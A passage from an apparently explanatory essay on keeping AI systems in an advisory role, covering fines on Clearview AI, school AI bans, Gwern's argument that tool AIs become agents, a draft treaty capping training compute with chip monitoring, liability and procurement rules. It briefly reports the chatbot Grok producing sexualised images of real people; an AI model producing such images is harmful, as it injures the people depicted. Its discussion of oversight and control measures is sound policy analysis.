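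Fines are harder to collect than to impose when the offender is abroad. The American company Clearview AI built a face-recognition database from images on the internet, a practice the AI Act now bans. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands had already fined it about €90 million in total under older privacy law. In 2023 France added a €5.2 million penalty because the company had not complied.

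Regulators can sometimes use other laws to address a harm before the AI Act covers it. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. The AI Act's ban on such images took effect only this month.

School bans test enforcement on a smaller scale. *Education Week* reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that the two largest American school districts announced in September 2026 that they would ban students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. New York had already blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, but dropped that policy four months later.

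A school can control its own computers and supervise pupils in the classroom, but it cannot monitor their phones at home. The bans may therefore change classwork much more than homework. A teacher who wants to know what pupils can do alone can have them do important writing in class.

### The pull towards acting

Even a well-enforced rule that AI may only advise would face commercial pressure. The writer Gwern Branwen gave the classic argument in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool" gives information to a person, who then acts, while an "agent" acts by itself. Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools because waiting for people is slow. If a job has 60 steps, and each takes a system one minute to do and a person ten minutes to approve, the approvals lengthen the job from one hour to eleven.

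Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that passively receives data. A developer who forbids all such choices will have a less capable system as well as a slower one.

Developers have largely moved toward AI agents, as Gwern expected. The software tasks that METR uses to measure AI now include some that would take a skilled person more than a day, and nobody could approve every step of such a task without losing most of the benefit. Mistral presents Large 4 as an advance in "agentic coding and cybersecurity".

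But the pressure is weaker where mistakes can do serious harm. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games in hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. A town likewise cannot let an AI system learn by making thousands of bad planning decisions. The council is more likely to approve the system's suggestions faster and faster until its approval means little, and a rule that requires a person to sign would not prevent that.

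### Stronger means of enforcement

Defenders of confinement can point to several means of enforcement that do not depend on reading messages. The most ambitious is a limit on computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Inspectors would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check how they were used, with help from intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers.

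Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many chips. A chip that does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take 63 years to reach the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a developer who wanted to reach it in a month would need about 760 chips. Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on about 4,000 chips for roughly two months. At the same speed, that comes to about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit.

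The limit restricts a model's size, not its use, so it would permit a small system that ranks welfare claimants and forbid a large one that designs batteries. It would also weaken over time, because better methods get more ability out of the same computing each year, so the draft would restrict some research as well. Scher and colleagues designed the limit to prevent superintelligence rather than to protect bodies such as town councils, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

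Liability applies after harm has occurred. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, although the airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. A new European product liability law will treat as a product any software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data. These rules give companies a reason to be careful when somebody could prove a loss and trace it to the software. A town that regrets its sea wall in thirty years probably couldn't prove a loss or trace it to the software.

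Procurement rules, which govern how public bodies buy things, are probably more useful to a council. A contract can require the supplier to keep records, allow outside tests and switch off functions that the council does not want. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, offers local governments standard contract terms and a form on which suppliers describe how they trained and tested a system. Procurement rules don't cover a councillor who consults a free chatbot, because the council has no contract with the supplier.

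Defenders can also argue that strict settings have already slowed the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of predictive optimisation, which means using predictions about people to make decisions about them, and found that most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. One reason for caution is that complicated models can fail in ways nobody notices beforehand. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

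This is good evidence that institutions can resist a new technology for a long time, but they were resisting complexity. They already used simple formulas to make social decisions, so they had not maintained the boundary between technical and social problems. The British asylum summaries also show that a language model can come into use in a high-stakes process within a few years.

### Broken rules and useless rules

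Confinement could still be useful even though none of these measures would stop every violation. Critics sometimes treat imperfect enforcement as proof that confinement is pointless, but many useful rules are broken every day. Suppose that 600 of a country's 1,000 councils would let an AI system choose their flood plans if the law allowed it, and that 60 of them would do so secretly if the law banned it. The ban would stop the other 540.

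The same record could be disastrous if the purpose of confinement were to prevent a single terrible event. Suppose 100 developers could each build a system capable of causing a catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance of breaking a rule against doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one breaks the rule is 63%. Confinement therefore needs near-perfect enforcement to serve that purpose, but not to keep elected people making public decisions.

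Some rules would probably change nobody's behaviour, such as a law requiring chatbot users to tick a box saying that their question is technical, or an order to delete copies of Large 4 that nobody can find. A law requiring public bodies to publish the reasons for a decision, name the person responsible and disclose any AI advice would change behaviour. Officials could still break it, but they would have to hide information from colleagues, auditors and opponents, and a court could overturn the decision if they were caught.
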